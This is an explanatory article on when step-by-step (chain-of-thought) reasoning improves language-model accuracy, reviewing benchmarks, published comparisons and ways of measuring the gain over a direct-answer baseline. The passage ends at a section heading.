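# Is Step-by-Step Reasoning Always Necessary? How Its Benefit to Language Models Depends on the Task

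## What step-by-step reasoning is and how it became the default

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token can be a word, a piece of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. To produce each token, the model runs all the text so far through a stack of layers, which is called a forward pass. Each layer works on the output of the layer below, and the top layer's output is used to give a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. Software then picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end of the text and starts the next forward pass.

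A language model uses the same number of layers for every question, so if it must answer immediately, it has the same depth of computation for "What is 2 + 2?" as for a six-step problem. It can get more depth only by writing more, because each extra token brings another forward pass that can draw on everything written so far. The intermediate reasoning a model writes before its final answer is called chain of thought, and a reply that gives the final answer without it is called a direct answer.

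Take a problem of the kind children get at school:

> A ferry holds 18 cars. It makes 5 full crossings in the morning and 6 half-full crossings in the afternoon. The fare is $4 per car. What is the total of the fares that day?

The direct answer is "576", which is one to three tokens, depending on how the model's vocabulary cuts up numbers. A chain of thought might look like this:

> A full crossing carries 18 cars, so 5 crossings carry 5 × 18 = 90 cars. A half-full crossing carries 18 / 2 = 9 cars, so 6 crossings carry 6 × 9 = 54 cars. Altogether that is 90 + 54 = 144 cars. At $4 each, the ferry takes 144 × 4 = $576. The answer is 576.

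That comes to roughly 90 tokens, and so to roughly 90 forward passes instead of a handful. Now a question of everyday knowledge:

> Maya's coat is soaking wet from the rain. Where should she hang it so that the carpet stays dry? (A) wardrobe (B) bedroom (C) shower (D) clothes shop (E) suitcase

Here the direct answer is "C", a single token. With reasoning first, the reply grows to about 50:

> A soaking wet coat drips, so it needs a floor that can take water. A wardrobe, a bedroom or a suitcase would get damp. A clothes shop is not a place to dry a coat. A shower has a drain. The answer is C.

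The last multiplication in the ferry chain depends on the number 144, which doesn't appear in the problem. The coat chain has no such intermediate result. Each of its sentences gives a reason for or against some option, and most of them could be reordered without harm.

### The benchmarks

Researchers compare the two ways of answering on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A model's accuracy is the percentage of questions it answers correctly.

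The ferry problem imitates those in GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 human-written word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). About 1,000 of them serve as the test. Each problem takes between 2 and 8 steps, nearly all of them basic arithmetic, and the researchers thought a bright middle school student should be able to solve every one. The model must produce a number rather than choose from a list, so blind guessing almost never works. Only the final number is graded, so an answer reached through faulty reasoning still gets full credit if the number is right.

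The coat question is modeled on those in CommonsenseQA, a dataset that Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (*CommonsenseQA*, 2018) built from a database of everyday relations between concepts. They showed a paid worker one concept, such as a river, and three others that stand in the same relation to it, such as a waterfall, a bridge and a valley. The worker wrote three questions, each with exactly one of the three as its answer, and then added two more wrong options to each. The dataset has 12,247 questions with five options apiece, so a random guess is right 20% of the time. People scored 89% and the best model of the day 56%. The researchers examined 100 of the questions by hand and counted an average of 1.75 kinds of everyday knowledge per question, such as where things usually are or what causes what. The answers to the official test questions are not public, so evaluators generally use the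 validation set, a smaller portion with public answers. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) uses the first 500 questions of that set.

StrategyQA also tests general knowledge, but its questions take multiple steps to answer. Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?*, collected 2,780 yes-or-no questions whose wording does not reveal how to answer them. To answer the one in the title, a person has to think of comparing when Aristotle lived with when the laptop was invented. People got 87% right. *Rethinking with Retrieval* (2023) reports an average of about 2.93 steps per question, which is near the low end of the range for GSM8K. Unlike GSM8K problems, though, these questions typically require a model to recall two or so facts and make one comparison, without keeping a running total.

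The remaining two are broader exams. ARC, introduced in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018), contains 7,787 school science questions for ages 8 to 13 or so, usually with four options. Clark and colleagues ran two crude programs on all of them. One searched a large body of web text for a sentence stating the answer, and the other measured which option's words tend to appear near the question's words. The 2,590 questions that both programs got wrong became the Challenge set, and the other 5,197 became the Easy set. The Easy set includes a question about what a barometer measures, since many web pages mention barometers and pressure together. The Challenge set includes one about which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it (its luster). Challenge questions are therefore hard to answer by search or word association, but they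 don't necessarily need many reasoning steps.

MMLU has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, with four options each and a guessing rate of 25%. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) ended each prompt with "Answer:" and counted as the model's answer whichever of the letters A to D it rated most probable as the next token. The model could not write out any reasoning first, so MMLU was originally a test of direct answers, even on its mathematics questions.

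### Where the technique came from

Wang Ling and colleagues trained models to explain their way to an answer on math word problems in 2017, before today's large models. The GSM8K paper, by Cobbe and colleagues, gave an early sign of how much this could matter. Models with 6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) solved 20.6% of the test problems when trained to write full solutions, but 5.2% when trained to give only the final answer.

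A couple of months later, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) offered an explanation in *Show Your Work*. A model that answers in one forward pass has a fixed number of layers and a fixed amount of computation, so it cannot do more computation for a harder problem. They trained models to write out the stages of a calculation in what they called a scratchpad, such as each column of a long addition with the digit to carry, before giving the result. Models trained this way on numbers of up to eight digits could solve some additions with nine and ten digits, and larger models solved more. Models trained without the scratchpad failed completely on the longer numbers. On evaluating polynomials, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on direct answers got 31.8% right, and one trained with the scratchpad got 50.7%.

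Both of those results required training. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got the effect from a prompt alone in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the paper that popularized the term "chain of thought". Their comparison prompt gave the model a few example questions with answers but no reasoning, then the real question. The new prompt added reasoning to each example answer, and a large enough model then wrote out its reasoning for the real question too. They tested this on arithmetic and commonsense questions, so the two can be compared. The figures below show accuracy with direct answers, then with a chain of thought, followed by the gain in percentage points in brackets.

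| Model | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 20B | 4.1 → 4.4 (+0.3) | 34.2 → 51.4 (+17.2) | 59.0 → 53.3 (−5.7) |
| LaMDA 137B | 6.5 → 14.3 (+7.8) | 53.6 → 57.9 (+4.3) | 62.4 → 65.4 (+3.0) |
| GPT-3 175B | 15.6 → 46.9 (+31.3) | 79.5 → 73.5 (−6.0) | 65.9 → 65.4 (−0.5) |
| Codex | 19.7 → 63.1 (+43.4) | 82.3 → 77.9 (−4.4) | 67.1 → 73.2 (+6.1) |
| PaLM 540B | 17.9 → 56.9 (+39.0) | 78.1 → 79.9 (+1.8) | 68.6 → 77.8 (+9.2) |

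The three strongest models gained between 31 and 43 points on GSM8K, but on CommonsenseQA two of them got worse and the third barely changed. Their results on StrategyQA fell in between. (For PaLM with a chain of thought, the paper's main text gives 75.6 on StrategyQA instead of 77.8, which would make the gain 7 points.) UL2, the smallest model in the table, gained a lot on CommonsenseQA and nothing on GSM8K. It was probably too poor at arithmetic for steps to help, and its direct score on CommonsenseQA was low enough to leave plenty of room for improvement. So even in 2022, the gain depended on the model as well as the kind of question.

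Step-by-step reasoning did not help on all arithmetic problems. On a set of one-step word problems, PaLM scored 94.1% with or without it, while on a set that takes several steps, it raised PaLM's score from 42.2% to 94.7%. Wei and colleagues also tested whether the extra tokens would help regardless of their content. They had LaMDA write a row of dots before its answer to GSM8K problems, as many as the characters in the equation it needed, and it scored 6.4%, about the same as with no steps. It scored 6.1% when it wrote the reasoning after the answer and 14.3% when it wrote the reasoning first. For LaMDA, at least, the benefit depended on both the content of the steps and their position before the answer.

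Later the same year, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) removed the worked examples in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They began the model's reply with "Let's think step by step", let the model continue, and then used a second prompt to extract the final answer. GPT-3's accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K but fell from 68.8% to 64.6% on CommonsenseQA. The researchers reported no gain on commonsense tasks, though they found many of the reasoning chains sensible. Their StrategyQA results show that the direct-answer baseline can depend heavily on the prompt. GPT-3 scored 12.7% when answering directly with one wording of the request for an answer and 54.3% with another. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the lower figure presumably reflects replies that never gave a usable yes or no.

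### Three ways for reasoning to be "on"

People used the phrase widely because it could be added to any question and required no examples. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) thought that many readers of the research had come to expect a chain of thought to beat a direct answer on nearly all reasoning problems. By then, users were also losing control over whether a model reasoned step by step, and "reasoning" had come to mean three separate things.

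Step-by-step reasoning can mean that a model writes out steps because the prompt asks for them, as in the experiments of 2022. The model would otherwise answer directly, so whoever writes the prompt decides whether it uses steps.

Step-by-step reasoning can also mean that a model writes out steps without being asked. Developers include a lot of step-by-step material in post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. As Sprague and colleagues note, ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 3.1 emerged from this stage giving a chain of thought by default on reasoning problems. Models now almost always do this on arithmetic. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) tested 29 models with freely downloadable weights on GSM8K. When the prompt did not mention showing work, nearly every reply was longer than 16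 tokens, far more than a number needs.

The third meaning is a built-in reasoning mode. The developer trains the model to reason at length before it replies, without being prompted to, and usually keeps the reasoning separate from the reply. OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, were early and influential examples. Anthropic calls this mode "thinking" in its Claude models. Users of these models see at most a summary of the reasoning, written by a different model, and many of these models don't show even that by default.

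Confusing the second meaning with the third leads to mistakes, because a model can still write out its reasoning when its reasoning mode is off. Ariel and colleagues tested Qwen4-Max, a flagship commercial model, with the mode off and an instruction to give only the final answer. It still replied at length to 76% of the GSM8K questions. A second model judged 80 of its long replies from across the tests and found a reasoning step in every one. Anyone relying on the setting alone would have recorded these replies as direct answers.

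Step-by-step reasoning began as an option, then became the default, and in some models can no longer be turned off. *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, shows this progression in the settings it lists for each Claude model. Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 do not think unless the request turns thinking on. Opus 5 thinks by default, and a developer can turn that off except at the two highest effort settings. Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 return an error to any request that tries to turn thinking off, while the smaller Haiku 5.5 still allows it at most settings. Ariel and colleagues report that the current flagship models of three leading developers reason by default and reject requests with reasoning switched off.

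Anthropic's stated reason is that a model answering in a single pass has no chance to check its work or change course. It gives proofs, tricky bugs and long tasks in which the model acts on its own as examples, and few people would consider the wet coat example comparable to these.

Fable 5.2's reasoning mode is permanently active, but Anthropic says the model determines when and how much to think, and it may skip thinking altogether on a simple request. This differs from always-on reasoning, in which the model writes a chain of thought for every question. The choice between reasoning and answering directly has moved from the user to the model, and whether the model chooses well depends on the same facts a user would have needed.

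Whether step-by-step reasoning is necessary depends on the question and the model, so it is more useful to ask how much accuracy a particular model loses on a particular kind of question without it. Without the steps, GPT-3 scored about 30 points lower on GSM8K and a few points higher on CommonsenseQA, but these differences may not hold for a model built four years later. Measuring them for a newer model requires direct answers for comparison, which are hard to get from a model that reasons without being asked.

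## Measuring the gain over a direct answer

Written as a formula, the gain from a chain of thought on a set of questions is

> gain = C − D

where C is accuracy with a chain of thought and D is accuracy with a direct answer. Researchers get C in much the same way everywhere. They get D in several ways, and for some models the choice decides the result.

Qwen3-8B is a small open model with a built-in reasoning mode that users can switch off. Ariel and colleagues found that it solved 94.0% of GSM8K problems with a chain of thought. When they started its answer for it and stopped it a few tokens later, it solved 25.9%, which makes the gain 68 points. In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) switched the reasoning mode off and let the model write up to 512 tokens, and it scored 93.1%. If that counts as a direct answer, the gain is about 1 point. But the replies averaged 152 tokens,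 longer than the chain of thought for the ferry problem.

### Asking for a direct answer and forcing one

Ariel and colleagues measured D in two ways. Both used the same prompt, which asked the model to give only its final answer and to put it in a box, using a formatting command common in mathematical text. For the requested baseline, they did not constrain the reply. For the forced baseline, they started the reply with the box command and its opening bracket, so the model had to continue from inside the box. They limited the continuation to 16 tokens, which left no room for steps.

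When asked for only the answer to one competition problem about dividing by a fraction, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 84 tokens, starting with the rule about multiplying by the reciprocal. It gave a wrong answer in 12 tokens when forced to answer directly, and the right answer in 218 tokens when it used a chain of thought.

The main panel was the 29 downloadable models, which have up to 35 billion parameters and ran with any reasoning mode switched off. They answered all 1,319 GSM8K test problems; 398 problems with numeric answers from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems; and 25 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language puzzles. The BIG-Bench Hard results exclude one model. Because small changes in a prompt can shift accuracy, the researchers ran each condition under 24 randomly drawn templates and held back 24 more for checking. They also held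 back a fourth benchmark, HotpotQA, until they had finished analyzing the others. Its questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages supplied with the question, and because some answers are long names, its forced baseline allowed 64 tokens. The researchers then repeated the experiment with six larger models, the largest with 675 billion parameters, and, on 100 questions per benchmark, with the commercial flagship Qwen4-Max.

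A requested answer counted as long if it exceeded 16 tokens, the limit of the forced baseline. The variable w is the share of a model's requested answers that were long. Averaged over the panel, w was 43% on both mathematics benchmarks and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, it ranged from 0% for some models to 100% for others, so the same request produced direct answers from some models and something close to a chain of thought from others.

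A long reply doesn't always contain reasoning. A second language model read 2,525 of the requested answers and looked for at least one step that the question did not already state. It found one in at most 1% of the short answers, and in 63% of the long ones on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard. Most of the other long replies only added text, such as a restatement of the question. On GSM8K, a little over a quarter of all requested answers contained reasoning. w is therefore an upper limit on how often a model reasons.

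That reasoning raised scores. On MATH-500, long requested answers were right 38.0% of the time. On the same questions, the models scored 17.7% when forced to answer directly and 46.9% when they used a chain of thought. Where requested answers were short, they scored about the same as forced ones (24.3% and 27.9%). Models also replied at length more often on harder questions, where steps presumably matter most.

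Stricter wording reduced the problem, but models still answered a third of the GSM8K questions at length when the prompt forbade any working "under any circumstances". When models were forced to answer directly, their accuracy stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% under all six wordings tried.

Ariel and colleagues also looked at 20 published comparisons that used a direct answer as the baseline, and in 16 of them nothing stopped the model from reasoning in writing. Some of the 16 used prompts that asked for the final answer, some posed the question with no instruction, and some, including Wei and colleagues in 2022, showed example questions with only their answers. The last method is probably the safest, since five such examples cut w on GSM8K from 43.7% to 4.0% in the 29-model panel. The 2022 gains are therefore probably close to what a forced baseline would have given, while gains from studies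 that simply ask a recent chat model for its answer are less reliable.

### Which model appears to gain more

The choice of baseline can change which model seems to benefit more from step-by-step reasoning. Among the larger models on GSM8K, Mistral Large 3 gained slightly more than Llama 3.1 70B over the requested baseline (40.4 points versus 38.8), but Llama gained much more over the forced baseline (60.6 versus 40.6). When asked for a direct answer, Llama still wrote long replies to 41% of the questions, compared with 0.3% for Mistral, so Llama's requested baseline already included much of the benefit of reasoning in steps.

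Changing the baseline reversed which model gained more in about one in five pairs of models across the panel (18% on BIG-Bench Hard, 20% on GSM8K and 21% on MATH-500). Changing only the prompt template reversed the order in 4% to 8% of pairs. Near-ties explain only some of the reversals. On MATH-500, 314 of the 406 pairs differed by more than 5 points under both baselines, and 50 of those still changed order.

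Some published conclusions depend on the choice of baseline. The researchers tested whether larger models gain more by comparing models of several sizes from the same developer. On MATH-500, larger models gained more in 7 of 8 series under the requested baseline but in only 4 under the forced one. On BIG-Bench Hard, they gained more in 6 series under the requested baseline and 8 under the forced one. Claims about which kinds of question benefit most seem to depend less on the baseline. The BIG-Bench Hard tasks that need a step-by-step procedure gained 14.5 points more than the language tasks under the requested baseline and 18.2 points more under the forced one. This agrees with the survey of 20 datasets by Sprague and colleagues.

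### Correcting for replies that contain reasoning

Suppose an evaluator knows a model's gain over the forced baseline and wants its gain over the requested one. Call the two baseline accuracies F and R. If long requested answers are as accurate as a chain of thought, and short ones as accurate as forced answers, then R is a weighted average of the two:

> R ≈ w × C + (1 − w) × F

Subtracting both sides from C gives

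> C − R ≈ (1 − w) × (C − F)

The right-hand side is the corrected gain. For Qwen4-Max on the 398 MATH-500 problems, the gain over the forced baseline was 16.0 points and w was 79%, so the corrected gain is 16.0 × (1 − 0.79), or about 3.4 points. The measured gain over the requested baseline was 2.7 points. The table shows this case and several others. The last four corrected gains come from applying the same formula to the published figures.

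| Model and benchmark | w | Gain over forced baseline | Corrected gain | Gain over requested baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen4-Max, MATH-500 | 79% | 16.0 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Qwen4-Max, GSM8K | 76% | 6.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Qwen4-Max, BIG-Bench Hard | 39% | 16.2 | 9.9 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GSM8K | 41% | 60.6 | 35.5 | 38.8 |
| Mistral Large 3, GSM8K | 0.3% | 40.6 | 40.5 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3.5 122B, GSM8K | 0.3% | 45.8 | 45.7 | 56.8 |
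| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, HotpotQA | 0.3% | 8.4 | 8.4 | 0.8 |

Qwen4-Max, one of the strongest models in the study, gained only 1.4 points on GSM8K's school arithmetic problems when asked for a chain of thought, largely because it also wrote steps when asked for a direct answer. When it was forced to answer without steps, its accuracy was 90.2%, against 96.3% with a chain of thought. The steps therefore added about 6 points, still far less than the 68 points for Qwen3-8B.

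On MATH-500, 84 of the 406 model pairs in the 29-model panel were ordered differently by forced-baseline gain than by requested-baseline gain. The correction reduced this number to 24. On GSM8K, it reduced the number from 83 to 48. On BIG-Bench Hard, the correction helped only when the researchers gave credit for right answers in the wrong format.

The correction fails on HotpotQA, where the corrected gains disagreed with the requested ones on 88 pairs, slightly more than the 84 without any correction. The median gain was only 0.7 points, so small disturbances were enough to reorder models. Length is also a poor sign of reasoning when the answer itself may be a long name. Only 20% of the replies longer than 16 tokens contained a reasoning step, and raising the cutoff to 64 tokens missed nearly all the replies that contained reasoning.

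The formula also can't fix every gap on GSM8K, because it only accounts for long replies. Qwen3.5 122B almost never replied at length, yet it scored 11 points lower when asked for an answer than when forced to give one.

### Modes and instructions that don't stop the reasoning

Like Qwen4-Max, Qwen3-4B keeps reasoning with its reasoning mode off. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Lock Expert*, found that its replies with the mode off averaged 1,583 tokens on MATH-500 and 12,506 on AIME 2024, a hard high-school competition. They suspected that the two modes interfere with each other because they share the same parameters, so they gave each mode its own copy of part of every layer. On AIME 2024, replies with the mode off then averaged 4,101 tokens, compared with 8,665 for a model trained on the same data without the split. Words such as "wait" and "hmm" became 17 times rarer and accuracy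 rose by 9 points, but the replies were still much longer than a direct answer.

The long replies that models give with their reasoning mode off do contain reasoning. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a judge model found it in 92% to 100% of three Qwen3 models' replies to mathematics and science questions. Further training can also change how a model replies in this mode. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with the mode off, rewarding it for correct answers. Its accuracy on AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%, and its replies grew from 2,700 tokens to 7,200. The mode is therefore not the same baseline after that training as it was before.

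A single sentence in the prompt can make the gain positive or negative. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Answer First, Reason Later*, tested LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which starts from a row of blanks and fills them in over many passes instead of writing from left to right. On GSM8K they tried three instructions:

| Instruction | Replies with reasoning | Median length in tokens | Accuracy |
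|---|---|---|---|
| Give only the final answer | 0.0% | 4 | 45.7% |
| End with the answer in a set form | 96.4% | 277 | 77.7% |
| Think step by step, then end with the answer in that form | 100.0% | 284 | 72.9% |

Thinking step by step gained 27 points over the first instruction but lost nearly 5 points against the second. The second instruction never mentions reasoning, so a researcher could easily take it for a neutral baseline.

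How well a model can be made to answer directly also depends on the form of the answer. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave six models three kinds of question and had a judge check the responses for reasoning. They also tried writing the start of the reply for the four models where this was possible. The accuracy columns cover those four models.

| Kind of question | Replies with reasoning, mode off | Replies with reasoning, strict request | Accuracy, mode off | Accuracy, reply begun for the model |
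|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no (BoolQ, StrategyQA) | 5.2% | 0.1% | 83.9% | 74.7% |
| Multiple choice (MMLU, MMLU-Pro) | 45.6% | 5.4% | 77.7% | 59.9% |
| Open answer (GSM8K, MATH) | 99.7% | 62.0% | 83.8% | 32.8% |

The open questions were all mathematics, so these results can't separate the effect of subject from that of answer form. To test answer form alone, Lei and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions that had numeric answers and gave the original and rewritten versions to Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode off. The model reasoned in 87% of its replies to the original versions, 90% when it had to produce the number itself, and 37% when it only had to say whether a proposed answer was right. So the form of the answer affects how often the model reasons, even when the underlying problem stays the same.

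This affects any comparison between arithmetic and commonsense tasks, because GSM8K answers are open-ended numbers, while CommonsenseQA offers five options and StrategyQA two. A requested baseline will therefore tend to understate the gain more on GSM8K than on the other two, and the true difference in gain is probably larger than studies with requested baselines suggest.

### Problems with forcing

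The forced baseline can also lower accuracy by disrupting how models give their answers. On yes-or-no questions, models wrote almost no reasoning when strictly asked for a direct answer, yet starting their reply with an open answer box lowered accuracy by about 9 points compared with that request. Lost reasoning can't explain this drop. Lei and colleagues saw models leave the box empty, fail to close it, or give one answer in the box and a different one afterwards, and only the first answer counted. Some of the 51-point fall on open questions must come from such disruption too, so that figure overstates the benefit of the written steps.

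The disruption seems to have been smaller in the experiment by Ariel and colleagues. In their median model, short answers given on request scored within 0.1 points of forced answers to the same MATH-500 questions, and 3.4 points below them on GSM8K. But another model scored 36.2% on MATH-500 when asked for an answer and 50.7% when forced to give one, although it almost never replied at length. They don't explain this gap.

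The forced baseline is better for testing whether written steps are necessary, because it actually removes them. A company deciding whether to add "think step by step" to a working product should use the requested baseline, with the exact wording it plans to use, because that is what its customers would otherwise get. Neither baseline shows whether a model worked out its answer or reproduced it from training data.

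### Other sources of error

Software usually finds the final answer by searching the reply for a pattern, and it counts a reply that doesn't fit as wrong. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), the share of replies to the easy ARC questions in which such a search found no answer ranged from 0.0% for several models to 98.7% for one. These failures distort the gain when they affect one condition more than the other. When asked for a direct answer on GSM8K, Qwen3.5 122B usually wrote the number without the required box. Strict scoring put its accuracy in that condition at 11.4% and its gain at 85.4 points. When Ariel and colleagues accepted numbers without the box, its accuracy rose to 40.2% and its gain fell to 56.8 points.

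Chance can also distort the comparison, especially when the gain is only a few points. Both conditions should use the same questions, and the analysis should compare the results question by question. Sida Wang's *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) likens this to exam scores, where a 10-point difference between two students means more if both sat the same exam. On a programming benchmark with 164 questions, the difference between two models that each score about 50% must reach 11 points to be statistically significant if the analysis ignores which questions each got right. Comparing question by question lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated replies lowers it to between 2 and 4. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls the improvement from question-by-question comparison "free" because it needs no extra data.

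The LLaDA results show how such a test works. Yeom and colleagues compared the second and third instructions on 247 questions. The model got the same result with both on 211 of them, so only the other 36 help show which instruction is better. It got 24 of those right only with the second instruction and 12 only with the third. If the instructions were equally good, each of the 36 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least that uneven would happen about 6.5% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the second is better. On a further 1,069 questions, the third instruction was again worse, by 2.6 points, with a 90% interval from 0.8 to 4.4.

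A limit on length can also make reasoning look harmful. With a 512-token limit, Nie and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B scored 93.1% with its reasoning mode off and 56.9% with it on. With the mode on, it finished within the limit on 37.4% of the problems and got 99.0% of those right. The limit cut off its reasoning on the rest, and it got 31.8% of those right. It caught up only when they raised the limit to 2,048 tokens, and it then used 744 tokens on average, compared with 153 with the mode off. Even a very high limit may not be enough. One model tested by Ariel and colleagues hit a limit of 30,720 tokens on 42% of GSM8K problems with its reasoning mode on. It scored 55.3%, compared with 96.3% with an ordinary chain of thought.

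Some researchers deliberately equalize output length. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) first ran the model without its reasoning mode and recorded the average number of tokens. It then capped the reasoning mode slightly below that number and prompted for a final answer whenever the cap interrupted the reasoning. This comparison shows which mode makes better use of a fixed number of tokens, but not how much accuracy a model loses when it can't write any steps.

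### A procedure for a sound comparison

1. Decide what the direct answer is for. Use the forced baseline to find out what the model can do without written steps, and the requested baseline to predict what users will get. If both matter, or if it is unclear how the model will be used, split the questions between the two. In a trial with 100 GSM8K questions, Ariel and colleagues found that a split limited the worst-case loss from choosing the wrong models to 1.83 points, against 2.78 for the better single baseline.
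2. Switch off any built-in reasoning mode and check the bill for reasoning tokens. If the model doesn't allow this, report the result as a comparison between two amounts of reasoning.
3. Run every condition on the same questions with the same templates, and try several wordings of the request for a direct answer.
4. Count the tokens in the requested answers and report w. Fifty questions are enough for a good estimate on mathematics. Read a sample of the long replies to see whether they contain reasoning, particularly if correct answers can be long.
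5. Read a sample of the forced answers too, looking for empty boxes and second thoughts. Score all conditions by the content of the answer, and report how many replies the software could not read.
6. Set the length limit high enough that the model nearly always finishes its chain of thought. Report how often it didn't, along with the average number of tokens in each condition.
7. Compare the conditions question by question, and give the gain with an interval. Use the corrected gain only where long replies really do contain reasoning and short ones score like forced answers.

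## Which kinds of question gain and which do not

Most research on chain of thought is about mathematics. To learn how far the benefit extends beyond it, Sprague and colleagues collected other researchers' published comparisons and ran their own on 20 datasets. The models they tested date from 2023 and 2024, before built-in reasoning modes became common.

### Published comparisons

The researchers started with all 4,642 papers from three research conferences held in 2024 and kept the 516 that mentioned chain of thought at least twice. Reading these by hand, they found 110 that had tested a model on the same dataset with a chain of thought and with a direct answer. These contained 1,218 such comparisons on 264 datasets. When a paper had tried several prompts, the researchers took the best result for each way of answering. They left out experiments in which the model could use outside tools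 or answered by combining several chains. They sorted the tasks into 14 categories by what each task requires, ignoring how well models did on it.

Three categories clearly gained. Symbolic tasks, which a short program could solve (sorting words, for example, or finding the shortest path through a network), gained 14.2 points on average, mathematics 12.3 and logic 6.9. Average accuracy across the three rose from 45.5% without step-by-step reasoning to 56.9% with it. In the other eleven categories, which include commonsense, expert knowledge, reading comprehension and text classification, it rose from 56.1% to 56.8%. Sprague and colleagues don't count that 0.7-point gain as a success, because a chain of thought uses more computation, and combining the direct answers to several prompts could have used the same computation.

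Some tasks outside the three categories gained a lot, and the researchers examined the ten that gained most. Several contain a symbolic task. One spatial puzzle, for example, requires counting the steps taken in each direction. A set of moral questions in MMLU asks about two scenarios at once, so the model must combine two judgments to pick an option. Others have no such explanation, including a private dataset for judging the quality of dialogue and a task in which models state how confident they are.

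The survey inherits the weak baselines of the papers it covers, so it probably understates the gains, especially in mathematics.

### Twenty datasets and fourteen models

In their own experiments, Sprague and colleagues tested 14 models, ranging from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For the baseline, they asked the models to answer directly but did not force them to, and they checked where the answer appeared in each reply. On GSM8K, every model's answer began, on average, within the first 37 characters, compared with 437 to 1,048 characters when the model reasoned first. The baseline was therefore probably close to one that forces direct answers.

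In the paper's headline results, Llama 3.1 8B gained 66.9 points on GSM8K and Llama 3.1 70B gained 41.6 on MATH. The table gives the average gain across all 14 models, calculated from the scores in the paper's appendix, and the smallest and largest gains.

| Dataset | What it tests | Accuracy, direct → with steps | Average gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School word problems | 32.1 → 84.4 | +52.2 | +22.7 to +67.2 |
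| GSM8K-Hard | The same with larger numbers | 12.9 → 43.5 | +30.6 | +4.9 to +43.4 |
| MATH | Competition problems | 21.7 → 49.3 | +27.6 | +0.2 to +45.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Logic and language puzzles | 50.3 → 65.6 | +15.3 | −2.1 to +28.0 |
| FOLIO | Formal logic in plain English | 58.1 → 64.7 | +6.5 | −0.5 to +17.2 |
| StrategyQA | Yes-or-no questions in several steps | 68.7 → 73.0 | +4.3 | −2.7 to +10.3 |
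| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 85.4 → 87.8 | +2.5 | −1.3 to +10.7 |
| WinoGrande | Which of two nouns fits a sentence | 71.8 → 74.1 | +2.3 | −2.8 to +7.3 |
| ARC-Easy | Easier school science | 92.8 → 93.6 | +0.8 | −0.9 to +4.8 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical tasks | 86.4 → 86.4 | +0.1 | −5.2 to +4.5 |
| MuSiQue | Connecting facts from several texts | 63.5 → 62.4 | −1.2 | −12.7 to +4.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 79.2 → 77.9 | −1.3 | −6.4 to +1.6 |
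| SIQA | Social situations | 68.2 → 66.9 | −1.3 | −4.6 to +2.4 |

On GSM8K, even Llama 2 7B, which gained the least from step-by-step reasoning, gained more than any model did on any commonsense set. High direct scores on the commonsense sets explain only part of the difference. On CommonsenseQA, the models missed an average of 21% of the questions when they answered directly. People score about 10 points higher, so the models had room to improve, but step-by-step reasoning produced no improvement.

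The smaller gains and losses arise partly because the software could not find an answer in some replies. On ARC-Challenge, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2 7B gained the most from a chain of thought (10.7 and 8.6 points), but the software found no answer in about 10% of their direct replies, compared with less than 1% of their replies with a chain of thought. The other 12 models gained only 1.3 points on average. On CommonsenseQA, Llama 3.1 8B lost the most, 6.4 points, but the software found no answer in 8.6% of its replies with a chain of thought and only 1.1% of its direct ones. If the researchers counted such replies as wrong, that would account for most of the loss.

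Models might have seen the GSM8K answers during training. If so, they would have recalled some of the direct answers, and the measured gain from step-by-step reasoning would be too small. GSM8K-Hard helps with this problem because its larger numbers make memorized answers useless. The larger numbers also make the arithmetic harder, and accuracy fell both with and without step-by-step reasoning, but the gain was still 31 points.

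Some tasks that seem to need careful reasoning gained very little from a chain of thought. The LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, has had a section of scheduling puzzles, such as deciding which of eight students can report on which day under a list of rules. Average accuracy on these was 25.9% with direct answers and 28.0% with a chain of thought, while guessing among the five options would give 20%. The puzzles require only logic, but the models of 2024 mostly could not solve them even when they wrote out the steps, and a chain of thought helps only if the model can carry out the steps correctly. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, average accuracy was about 24% in both conditions, no better than guessing, so we can learn little from that dataset about the value of writing out steps.

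### The equals sign

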